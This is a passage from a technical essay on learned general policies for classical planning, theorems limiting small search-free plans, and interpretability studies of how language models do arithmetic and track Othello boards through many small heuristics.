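The method needs the complete state space of every training problem, which limits it to small ones. Bonet and Geffner's 2025 method instead starts from plans found by an ordinary planner. It looks for a simple set of features that change at every step of those plans and distinguish good steps from bad ones. If the resulting policy gets stuck, the planner supplies another good step. If the policy reaches a dead end, the method adds the step that led there to the bad ones. For block-clearing, a single plan of seven steps was enough, and the process took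 about ten seconds. For Ferry, the method found a policy with four features, five rules and no registers.

Bonet and Geffner tried 34 domains and found policies that solved all the training problems in 20 of them. One of the 20 was a version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, with a single box on a seven-by-seven grid. Its policy needed 50 rules and 15 features to solve eight problems, and they call it highly overfit. Although it consists of rules, it is closer to a lookup table than the block-clearing policy is. In 11 of the 14 domains where the method failed, some necessary step changed no feature in the pool. The features can express roughly what two-variable logic with counting can, which excludes many relations among three or more objects.

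Graph neural networks have a similar limit, but they do not need a pool of features. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained a network that assigns a list of numbers to each object and updates it using messages from related objects. If block D is on block C, the two exchange messages through a function learned for the relation "on". The network uses the same function for every such pair, so the number of weights does not depend on the number of blocks. The network also represents each legal action and estimates how good it is. During training, a best-first search used these estimates to look for plans, and its results improved the estimates.

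This is amortization, and the trained network could then work without the search. Taken literally, the working definition of search would still cover a network that scores the legal actions and takes the best, along with any classifier that scores its possible answers. After training on problems with fewer than 30 blocks, the network solved problems with 488. Its policy consists of learned weights, so it is much harder to inspect than a page of rules. Aichmüller and colleagues acknowledge that people can understand symbolic policies and prove them correct, but say the methods for learning them do not scale well.

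Language models have since made it much easier to obtain symbolic policies. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) used them to write policies as programs, PDDL being the standard language for describing planning domains. Drexler and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write the features, registers, modes and rules directly, and combined it with automatic checks in a loop:

1. One instance of the model proposes a policy for the domain.
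2. A checker tests it for structural termination.
3. The program runs the policy on the training problems, then verifies that every option the policy allows there leads to the goal.
4. If any of this fails, the model receives the evidence, such as a cycle or the state where the policy got stuck, and revises its proposal.
5. A second instance of the model tries to come up with settings that produce problems on which the policy fails. A problem joins the training set only if a planner can solve it and the policy cannot.

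For Ferry, the first proposal succeeded. It had six features, five modes and six rules. Learning took 23 minutes and cost about $1.30 in computation.

### Testing and proving generalization

The simplest evidence that a policy generalizes is its performance on problems much larger than those it was trained on. The Ferry policy was trained on problems with at most 26 objects and solved all 90 test problems, which had up to 1,461. Bonet and Geffner's policy for arranging blocks in any configuration was trained on problems with ten blocks and solved all the test problems, which had 20 to 45, but in some states no single action fit its rules and a shallow search was needed. Their policy for Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches, solved every training problem but only 41.7 per cent of the larger ones.

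Failures like this are possible even when some of a policy's properties have been proved. Drexler and colleagues' checker proves that a policy terminates on every problem in its domain, but it proves that the policy reaches the goal only on individual training problems (338 of the 360 for Ferry). The evidence that the policy reaches the goal on the rest of the class comes from tests.

A person can sometimes close this gap by hand, as with the argument that the table always has room. Until recently, computers could do so only in very simple cases, such as clearing a single block, Gripper, or deliveries with one vehicle. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) went much further by having a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write both a general solution and a proof that it always works. Both are written in Lean, a programming language in which a small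 trusted program checks every step of a proof. The theorem states that, for every problem that satisfies a written description of the class, each action in the resulting plan is possible when its turn comes and the final state meets the goal. The model succeeded in 12 of 13 standard domains.

One of their examples is Spanner, in which a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate to tighten loose nuts there. Each spanner works only once. The general solution is to pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut. This strategy depends on the description of the class, which must place all the usable spanners along the path. If there were too few of them, no strategy could work. Someone has to write that description, and the proof doesn't cover problems outside it.

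Stein and colleagues' solutions are also programs that take a problem and return a complete plan. The Spanner strategy compares no alternatives, but the theorem would also hold for a program that searched internally. Using the theorem to prove that a solution generalizes therefore doesn't show that the solution is reactive.

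## Problems that small search-free policies cannot solve

Clearing a block and ferrying cars have short policies partly because no permitted action can make the goal unreachable. In Sokoban, however, the worker can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and if it belonged somewhere else, the puzzle can no longer be solved. A search-free policy has to avoid all such mistakes using only what it can work out from the current state. For some classes of problems, there are strong reasons to think that no small, fast policy can do this.

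The reasons come from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, which would make P and NP the same. Most researchers believe P and NP differ, and the results below rest on that assumption or a similar one.

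### A theorem about universal plans

Jonsson and colleagues took Ginsberg's definition of a universal plan, a function from situations to actions, and made it strict enough for proofs. They describe a domain by a list of facts that can be true or false and a list of actions with preconditions and effects. A universal plan must be sound, which means that it outputs only actions that are possible in the current state, and that it signals success exactly when the state meets the goal. It can also signal that it gives up. They then define four further properties:

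- *Acceptance-complete:* from every state where the goal is reachable, following the plan leads to it in a finite number of steps.
- *Rejection-complete:* from every state where the goal is unreachable, the plan eventually gives up.
- *Polynomial time:* the time to produce each action is at most polynomial in the size of the domain's description.
- *Polynomial space:* so is the size of the plan itself, together with any working memory it uses.

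Acceptance-completeness is the minimum requirement for a useful plan. Rejection-completeness alone is useless, since a plan can achieve it by giving up in every state except the goal. The theorem is that universal plans cannot in general be acceptance-complete and run in polynomial time and space, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

The polynomial hierarchy is a series of complexity classes, each containing the one before, that starts with P and NP. For a problem in NP, the task is to decide whether some x has a given property. One level up, it can be to decide whether some x has the property for every y, and each further level adds another "some" or "every". If the hierarchy collapsed, the classes would stop growing beyond a certain level. Complexity theorists widely expect that it does not collapse.

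The proof turns 3SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, into a planning domain. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause of a formula such as "(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z)".

1. For formulas with n variables, build a domain with one action that sets each variable to true and another that sets it to false. A variable cannot change once it has a value.
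2. For every possible clause, of which there are at most 8n³, add a fact recording whether the clause is ticked. Add actions that tick a clause when one of its terms holds.
3. Make it the goal to have every clause ticked. To pose a particular formula, start from a state in which every clause outside the formula already has its tick. The goal is then reachable exactly when the formula is satisfiable.
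4. Suppose that this domain has a small, fast, acceptance-complete universal plan, and run it from that state. Every action makes one more fact true and none false, so the run ends within 8n³ + 2n steps. It ends in success exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

The plan would therefore solve 3SAT in polynomial time. This would not quite show that P equals NP, because the theorem allows a different plan for each n and does not require a way to compute it. Such a plan is a form of polynomial advice, a short string supplied to an algorithm to help with every input of a given size. Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that if polynomial advice were enough to solve NP problems in polynomial time, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

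The proof uses very simple domains. No action makes a fact false, no action has more than two preconditions, and with 20 variables no plan needs more than 64,040 actions. The theorem also holds for any policy format. Jonsson and colleagues point out that it still applies when a policy uses the variables that Schoppers used to shrink his blocks-world plans.

Removing either the time limit or the size limit makes the task trivial. Without the size limit, the plan can be a tree that checks one fact at each level and stores the first action of a shortest solution for every state. With m facts, the tree has 2^m entries, but finding the right one takes only m checks. Without the time limit, a planning program of fixed size can find a shortest solution from the current state, output its first action, and start again after each step. The solutions must be shortest because a program that replans after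 every action could otherwise loop forever. For example, if the goal is to make p true and the program always returns "flip q, then make p true", it will keep flipping q and never make p true.

These two constructions are the lookup table and the search program from the maze. The theorem's proof does not depend on how the plan computes its output, so a search program that has to answer in polynomial time is subject to the same limit as a set of rules. A program can get round the limit by running for exponential time, and search is the usual way to use that time.

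The theorem implies that any family of plans within a fixed polynomial limit must fail on some formulas, but it doesn't give the size at which failures begin or how common they are. A policy that solved 99 per cent of the formulas it was given would not contradict the theorem.

Jonsson and colleagues show that one way around their own theorem is to let the plan choose actions at random. They consider domains in which every action can be undone, including suitable versions of blocks world and Towers of Hanoi. A plan that picks a possible action at random at each step will probably reach any reachable goal if it continues for long enough. If it hasn't succeeded by then, it can give up with a small, known risk of error. Each decision takes little time and memory, but the walk may need exponentially many steps, which shifts the work from choosing actions to carrying them out.

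### Short plans without a short policy

Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson show in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* that the difficulty need not come from long plans. They treat a reactive plan as a compressed collection of ordinary plans, one for each state from which the goal is reachable. They compare this with ways of compressing a single plan, such as a small program that takes a number i and quickly returns the i-th action.

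In the 3SAT domain, every solvable state has a plan short enough to write out in full, but no small, fast reactive plan covers all these states unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Other planning domains simulate a computer with limited memory, so that at most one action is possible in any state. A small reactive plan only has to take that action, even if the run lasts for an exponential number of steps. But there is in general no small program that can jump straight to the millionth action, again unless the hierarchy collapses. Compressing a plan is therefore a different problem from compressing the choice among plans, and plan length is a poor guide to whether a small policy exists.

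Knowing in advance that a solution exists does not help either. Bäckström and Jonsson (2012), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, turn each 3SAT formula into a planning problem that always has a solution. The first action commits the plan to proving either that the formula is satisfiable or that it is not. A plan that commits to satisfiability then assigns the variables and checks the clauses. A plan that commits to unsatisfiability counts through all 2^n assignments and points to a false clause in each, which takes more than two million actions for 20 variables. Only one of the commitments can lead to the goal, so a correct first action reveals whether the formula is satisfiable, and a policy for these problems would have to do nearly all of its hard computation before taking it. A single algorithm that could produce the actions of some plan for every solvable problem,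 with only a polynomial delay before each action, would therefore show that P equals NP.

### Networks that must grow with the problem

"Polynomial" is a loose limit, and a trained network has a fixed number of layers. In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) worked out what size of network is sufficient for a given class of problems. Their analysis covers graph neural networks, transformers and other networks that accept any number of objects. Depth is the number of layers. Breadth, which the paper also calls width, is the largest number of objects that the network represents jointly. A network of breadth 2 has a list of numbers for every pair of objects, so 50 objects require 2,500 lists, compared with 6.25 million at breadth 4.

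We can work out how large a policy needs to be by reasoning backwards from the goal. Suppose that block A is on block B and the goal is to clear B. The last action must be to lift A off, so A must first be clear and the gripper must be empty. If there is a block on A, the same reasoning applies to that block, and so on up the tower. While emptying the gripper, the robot has to keep A clear, or it might put the block it is holding back on A. The robot therefore has one condition to protect, however tall the tower is. The policy's breadth depends on how many conditions a solution must protect at once, and its depth depends on how long the chain of subgoals becomes.

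Problems then fall into three classes, which these examples illustrate for goals that consist of a single fact:

| Problem | Breadth | Depth | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | fixed | fixed | The robot can go directly from any room to any other |
| Blocks world | fixed | grows with the number of objects | Every block above the target adds another subgoal |
| Sokoban | grows | grows | No simple rule gives the order in which to move boxes out of the way |

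Networks built with the most general construction would themselves run a backward search in parallel, since each layer holds every set of subgoals a certain number of steps from the final goal. The networks can be much smaller if a simple rule can pick the right subgoal each time, because they then follow only one chain of subgoals. Blocks world has such a rule, but Mao and colleagues say that Sokoban does not. They also warn that small networks may not exist for problems where free space or carrying capacity is limited.

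The depth a network needs also depends on its input. If the input already records which blocks are *above* which, and not only which are directly *on* which, a single rule can find the top block of a tower and the depth no longer has to grow. The two-rule policy for clearing a block uses a similar shortcut, because its feature n, which counts the blocks above the target, is computed before any rule applies.

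Mao and colleagues trained networks on problems with about ten objects and tested them on up to 50. One task was to pick three matching objects in order, which should take two layers of backward reasoning. A two-layer network succeeded every time at every size, whereas a one-layer network succeeded 20 per cent of the time with ten objects and never with 50. In a delivery task that required finding a route, a three-layer network was enough for ten cities but succeeded only 23 per cent of the time with 50. A network whose depth increased with the number of cities always succeeded.

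In blocks world, by contrast, a three-layer network still cleared the target block every time, although the theory calls for growing depth. Mao and colleagues explain that a policy can always succeed by putting clear blocks on the table at random. The three-layer network's plans were longer, however, averaging 15.7 moves with 50 blocks, compared with 3.5 for a network whose depth grew. The sizes they derive are also upper bounds, since a construction shows that a network of a given size is large enough but doesn't rule out a smaller one. The entry for Sokoban therefore does not prove impossibility.

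### Marking the choices that need search

Drexler and colleagues accept these limits and ask how little search a policy needs. They start from the rule-based policies with registers and modes that solved Ferry. They first show that structural termination, which guarantees that every run ends, also limits the length of every run to a polynomial in the number of objects.

This is because no combination of mode and exact feature values can occur twice in a run. If one did, the rules used in between would form a loop. Structural termination requires every such loop to contain a rule that changes some feature in one direction, with no other rule in the loop changing it back, so that feature could not have returned to its old value. The block-clearing policy has one mode, a Boolean feature and a count. With 20 blocks the count runs from 0 to 19, which gives 2 × 20 = 40 possible combinations and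 at most 39 steps. The longest run takes 37 steps.

Given this bound, a policy that doesn't search runs in polynomial time, because it takes polynomially many steps, each in polynomial time, and never backtracks. If it solves every solvable problem in a class, running it once shows whether a given problem in that class has a solution, because it either reaches the goal or gets stuck. No such policy can therefore exist for a class where this question is NP-hard, unless P = NP. The condition is P = NP rather than a collapse of the polynomial hierarchy because a single policy must handle problems of every size.

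The polynomial bound also excludes some easy problems. Towers of Hanoi with d disks takes at least 2^d − 1 moves, so no structurally terminating policy can solve it for every d. Yet Bonet and colleagues' two-mode policy for three pegs is short and needs no search. Its termination has to be proved in some other way, so the limit here is on the method of certifying policies rather than on compact policies themselves.

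For the hard classes, Drexler and colleagues add a "choose" rule. Like an ordinary "load" rule, it puts an object into a register. A load rule is correct only if every object it permits would lead to the goal, whereas a choose rule needs only one that does. Suppose the Sokoban worker can push either of two boxes, and pushing the first would leave that box permanently misplaced. A load rule covering both boxes would be wrong, but a choose rule would be correct because a procedure called the scout tries the first box, follows the rest of the policy until it fails, and then returns to try the second. The scout does this before anyone carries out the plan, so its attempts fully count as candidate plans. It keeps alternatives only at choose rules and otherwise just follows the policy.

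Better features can reduce the number of choices, and each one replaces some search with a rule. In Sokoban, for example, a feature can rule out corners that are not goal locations as candidates.

Two numbers determine how much searching remains. The choice depth k is the number of points along a run where the policy has more than one candidate, and the choice width B is the largest number of candidates at any of them. The scout may have to try up to B^k complete sequences of choices. Three choices between two boxes give 2³ = 8 sequences, or 15 counting the empty and partial ones. Ten such choices give 1,024 complete sequences, and 30 give more than a billion. If k stays fixed as problems grow, the work remains polynomial. With 100 objects and a choice depth of three, there are at most a million complete sequences.

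The scout needs little memory even when k is large, because it stores only the path it is currently exploring. Ordinary planners keep a list of visited states, which can grow exponentially.

Choose rules extend these policies only from P to NP, since a run still has polynomial length and its plan can be checked quickly. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. So unless NP equals PSPACE, no structurally terminating policy can solve every Sokoban instance, even with choose rules. It is not known whether every class with plans of polynomial length has a policy of this kind.

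The experiments covered 35 domains from two standard benchmarks. The language model that wrote the policies had instructions to keep the choice depth small. In 25 domains the policies needed no choose rules at all. These include blocks world, Ferry, Gripper, Logistics, Rovers, Satellite and Spanner. The ten that did use them were Agricola, Freecell, Mprime, Nomystery, Peg Solitaire, Snake, Sokoban, Termes, Tetris and Woodworking. The scout solved 1,709 of the 1,890 test tasks, more than any of three established planners, but its advantage came entirely from the domains without choices:

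| | Tasks | Learned policies | Levitron | LAMA | BFWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No choose rules | 1,500 | 1,486 | 1,117 | 1,034 | 867 |
| With choose rules | 390 | 223 | 281 | 234 | 247 |
| Total | 1,890 | 1,709 | 1,398 | 1,268 | 1,114 |

The comparison is not quite even, because the three planners work on any domain without preparation, whereas each policy was learned for its own domain. Still, the policies without choose rules missed 14 tasks, all in the Grid domain, while those with choose rules did worse overall than planners that search everywhere.

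The hard domains also took more effort to learn. Most policies without choose rules needed a single proposal from the language model and cost between $1 and $3. Freecell, Mprime, Snake and Sokoban each took between 11 and 20 proposals and cost between $30 and $73. One of the two Sokoban policies had 182 rules, 50 of them choose rules, and solved only three of its 30 test tasks.

The division between domains broadly follows known complexity results. Deciding whether a plan exists is in P for blocks world, Logistics, Rovers and Satellite, and NP-complete for Freecell and Mprime. But a choose rule does not prove that a domain requires search, because a policy can also end up searching when its features are too poor to show which option is right. When Drexler and colleagues removed the features that can relate three or more objects, the language model used choose rules in four more domains, including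 Rovers, all of which are tractable. The Rovers policies still solved every test task, but on one task the scout faced more than 2,300 real choices.

Results varied widely across the ten domains with choose rules. The scout solved every task in Agricola and in Woodworking, where the best of the three planners solved 16 of 30. In Peg Solitaire, a legal jump can leave the remaining pegs unsolvable, so the policy chooses both a peg and a landing place for nearly every jump. It has only five rules and solved 27 of 30 tasks. The scout solved only one task in Nomystery.

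A large choice depth did not always mean a long search. One Snake task that the scout solved had a choice depth of 11,530. Even with only two candidates at each point, the limit on the number of attempts would have 3,471 digits, yet the scout finished within half an hour. It tried candidates in no particular order, so most of those choices cannot have mattered much. In the larger of the two Sokoban test sets, the learned policy solved 40 of 90 tasks, close to the 41 to 46 that the planners solved, even though no policy of its kind is likely to solve them all. The theorems concern policies that must succeed on every solvable instance. They do not rule out a policy that is right most of the time, which can be enough in games such as chess, where a player can win without finding the best move in every position.

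## How many small heuristics produce one answer in a trained network

A general policy follows one rule at a time, so each rule has to be right whenever it applies. A trained network applies many heuristics at once and adds up their effects, so each one can be vague or sometimes wrong as long as the total gives the right answer.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or short numbers. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the token with the highest score is its most likely output. Many contributions to these scores come from neurons in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process one position in the text at a time. Attention heads, the other main parts, copy information between positions. Each neuron computes one number from its input, its activation. It multiplies a fixed list of output weights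 by that number and adds the result to a running total that passes through the network. Leaving aside some rescaling, the score of an answer r to an input x is a sum over neurons:

```
score(r) = a1(x) × w1(r) + a2(x) × w2(r) + a3(x) × w3(r) + ...
```

Here a1(x) is the first neuron's activation on x, and w1(r) is how much its output weights favour r. A neuron implements a heuristic if it is active on a recognisable class of inputs and its output weights favour answers that suit that class.

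In an invented example, a model with only five heuristics has to add 38 and 47:

| Active when | Raises answers | Score for 85 | for 75 | for 83 | for 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers are in the 30s or 40s | from 60 to 98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The first is 35–39 and the second 45–49 | from 80 to 88 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The last digits are 8 and 7 | ending in 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One number is even and one is odd | that are odd | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
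| The first number is below 40 | below 80 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **6** | **5** | **4** | **4** |

The most specific heuristic raises the scores of nine answers and the least specific raises the scores of 99, but only 85 reaches a score of 6. The last heuristic is wrong here, but the others outweigh it. Without the second heuristic, the model would answer 65 or 75, and without the third, 81, 83, 85 and 87 would tie. Removing any one of the other three still leaves 85 with the highest score, so deleting a heuristic may not change the answer to a given sum.

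### Arithmetic in four language models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a mechanism much like this in four language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The models got no extra arithmetic training. The prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic operations with numbers up to 300. They chose only problems with single-token answers, so that a model has to produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

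Activation patching first identified the parts of each model that matter. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs do most of the remaining computation. Probes could read the correct answer accurately only at that position, and only from layer 16 onwards. With every other part held at its average output, the identified parts accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. For each operation, the model needed only about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later MLP layers, or 3,200 in total. The operations share only some of these neurons.

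Next, they plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem. Many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those answers, including the correct 158 in the example above. Another responds when the two numbers are equal and raises the score of "0". Others respond to results that are multiples of 8, or to results with a 6 in the tens place. Some neurons respond to only one of the numbers, such as a first number below 100. These often supply information to later layers instead of raising the scores of plausible answers themselves.

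A program then compared every important neuron with a catalogue of such heuristics. If a heuristic covered 500 problems, the program took the 500 problems on which the neuron was most active. For neurons that raise answers directly, it also considered how much they raised the correct one. The neuron matched if the heuristic covered at least 60 per cent of the selected problems. By this standard, 91 per cent of the neurons implemented at least one heuristic. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the catalogue included many overlapping ranges, remainders and digit patterns, and a neuron could match a heuristic even if up to 40 per cent of the selected problems fell outside it.

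The ablation experiments are better evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. They say accuracy on the covered problems did not fall further because several heuristics support each answer and some neurons stay inactive on problems they ought to cover. In a second experiment, they worked out which heuristics should apply to a particular problem and switched off neurons from those. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

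The models made plenty of mistakes even before any ablation:

| Accuracy (per cent) | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97 | 96 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama3-70B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 4 | 27 | 75 |
| GPT-J | 23 | 9 | 46 | 64 |

(The division scores flatter the two weaker models, because they count only the whole-number part of the result, which is 0 for half of the problems.)

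Nikankin and colleagues tested whether models fail on problems that few heuristics cover by comparing 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the score of the correct answer. The difference is small, so it explains the errors only in part.

Pythia-6.9B's final heuristics accumulated gradually during training, starting from the earliest saved copy that could do arithmetic reasonably well. Ablating the relevant neurons was about as damaging in that copy as in the finished model, so there was no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

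### Numbers on circles

Many of these heuristics are periodic. A neuron for even results, for example, is active on every second result, and one for results ending in 5 is active on every tenth. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that this periodicity comes from an orderly method. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models represent a number as a position on several circles at once, plus a position along a line. They call this shape a generalised helix:

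```
helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]
```

T is the number of steps in one full turn of a circle, and C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. To add 38 and 47 on the circle with period 10, where each step is 36 degrees, the model starts with 38 at 288 degrees and 47 at 252. The angles sum to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position for numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles sum to 306 degrees, the position of 85. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small transformers that learned to add remainders.

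To test whether the models use the helix, researchers gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number and patched in activations computed from the helix for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the model's real activations. A general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial fit by 3.09. A helix for the sum also fits the activations at the last position well. MLPs 14 to 18 appear to build this helix, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

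The evidence is stronger for the circles than for the rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the models use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but they could not isolate that step. The helix also did worse than the general-purpose summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0.

The two accounts overlap a good deal. If a neuron reads the period-10 circle, a plot of its activation against the two numbers would look like a heuristic for last digits. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but regard them as part of a larger collection. The remaining dispute is whether anything organises that collection.

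Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found some organisation in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could have moved six places round it. When they patched activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patching in the other direction tended to produce "14". It also produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of trials where the model had answered the month question wrongly, so in those trials the error came later, in the conversion to a month.

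Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 6 + 8, the period-2 group indicates that the sum is even, the period-5 group that it is 4 more than a multiple of 5, and the period-10 group that it ends in 4. Each neuron in a group contributes an arrow on the circle, and the arrows add up to one that points to the right position. Removing just the two period-2 neurons made the model more likely to give a neighbouring answer with the wrong parity.

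The model still adds by summing simple responses. One of the period-2 neurons is, on its own, a heuristic that recognises an even number plus an odd one. But the groups have a regular structure that "bag" does not suggest. Both studies may also be right about different layers, with the periodic neurons computing the sum and many of Nikankin's range and digit neurons then turning it into a token. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, did not analyse how it turns 14 into February, and had to enlarge the circular signals to ten times their natural size to steer its answers. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, where several of them work, therefore calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

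Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, divides the work in a similar way. When it adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum. Features for "near 36" and "near 60" lead to one for "the sum is near 92". A parallel path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The estimate only has to be within about five of the true sum, because 95 is then the only candidate that ends in 5. The model doesn't need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, although it gives that as its method when asked how it got the answer.

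The feature for last digits 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. It helps the model complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changes the prediction to 1998. A heuristic that computes something narrow can therefore still be useful in many settings.

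### A network that plays legal Othello moves

Arithmetic has only two inputs, but similar heuristics can track a whole board. In Othello, a player places a piece so that it and another of their pieces enclose a straight line of the opponent's pieces, which then change colour. Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, was trained to predict which moves were legal next in random games written as lists of moves. Its training data did not include the rules or the state of the board.

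Earlier researchers had found that probes could read from the network's activations whether each square was blank, held a piece belonging to the player about to move ("mine"), or held an opponent's piece ("yours"). When they edited those activations, the predicted moves changed to match the edited board. This suggests that the network first reconstructs the board and then computes the legal moves. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, jylin04 and colleagues (2024) investigated how it does each step.

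One rule used in the reconstruction was traced to the first two layers. If a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are not blank, the network shifts its estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player. This is often right, but the rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4, so it also applies in positions where it should not. In those cases, later layers correct the estimate, and the network takes longer to settle on the state of the squares. Across many games, its estimates for individual squares rose and fell from layer to layer, as expected if it were adding up many unreliable rules.

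To study legal moves, the researchers looked for neurons that detect particular lines of pieces. Othello has 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. They scored each neuron, with 1 meaning that it was active on every board with one of its patterns and on no others. Over 60,000 boards, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Neurons in three of the middle layers covered 75.2 per cent of the patterns at that threshold, and 90.6 per cent at a threshold of 0.9. A few thousand such detectors can be enough for a game whose 64 squares can be filled in up to 3^64 ways, or about 3 × 10^30.

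The ablation results are more modest. Removing a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 per cent on average, compared with a change of 0.03 per cent for other squares. In the final layer, removing one raised the probability of its move by 15 per cent, so these neurons normally lower the probability of legal moves. jylin04 and colleagues suggest that they even out the probabilities, because moves in the training games were chosen at random from all legal moves. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which helps because corner squares are rarely playable early on.

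These numbers show that the network contains the detectors, but not that the detectors account for most of its play. jylin04 and colleagues planned to rebuild the network by hand from the rules they had found, which would be a much stronger test. They call the bag of heuristics their best guess and say they cannot rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm. About one in 10,000 of the network's top predictions is an illegal move, which a short program for the rules of Othello would never make.

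### When a sum of heuristics is an algorithm

In a comment on the Othello post, one reader pointed out that a standard circuit for adding binary numbers would also look like a bag of heuristics. Each gate performs a simple operation on a few inputs, and no gate is recognisably doing addition. The reader proposed a test from the theory of circuits. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so handling problems of every size takes a family of circuits. The family is uniform if a single program can generate all of them. By analogy, if a short description can generate all of a network's heuristics, they may amount to an algorithm that the network runs in parallel.

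The patterns for legal Othello moves pass this test. A short loop generates them all:

```
for each square on the board:
    for each of the 8 directions:
        for n = 1, 2, 3, ... while n + 1 squares remain in that direction:
            pattern: n opposing pieces, then one of your own
```

The loop produces exactly 1,036 patterns on an eight-by-eight board. A network with a perfect detector for each pattern would carry out the whole loop at once. Othello-GPT comes fairly close, but it had to learn the patterns separately for each square, whereas the loop would work just as well on a ten-by-ten board.

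The rules that reconstruct the board are harder to describe as compactly. The obvious exact method updates the board after every move, which can take 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. It also cannot pass a finished board from one move to the next, because each board is complete only in the later layers, where the earlier layers at the next move cannot use it. Approximate rules that correct one another may therefore be close to the best this network could do.

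For addition, the groups of neurons with different periods pass the test more easily, because "add the angles" describes them all. But they work only over a limited range, because 14 and 114 are in the same place on a circle with period 100. When Feucht and colleagues patched a month question with the sum 14 into an addition problem, the model's probabilities for 14 and 114 both rose.

Transformers can also learn addition as an algorithm that researchers can write down. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small model to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithms it used. They then copied its weights into a larger model, which learned to subtract by reusing the addition circuits. These models had to learn only arithmetic, whereas general language models learn it along with many other tasks.

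The limits of a heuristic become clearer on longer problems. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, attribute many of language models' arithmetic errors to a rule that looks only one digit ahead. "Lookahead" here refers to the next column of digits, not to future actions. A model that writes a sum from left to right has to account for carries before it reaches the columns that cause them. For 147 + 255, the first digit depends on whether the tens column carries. The tens digits add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do, and the rule doesn't take the units into account.

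For two numbers with random digits, the next column leaves the carry uncertain one time in ten. For four numbers, this rises to three times in ten because the units can carry up to 3. This matches Baeumel and colleagues' finding that the rule works fairly well for two numbers but fails for more. The carrying procedure in Levesque's Book B doesn't have this limit because it starts from the right and passes the carry along.

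### The heuristics hypothesis

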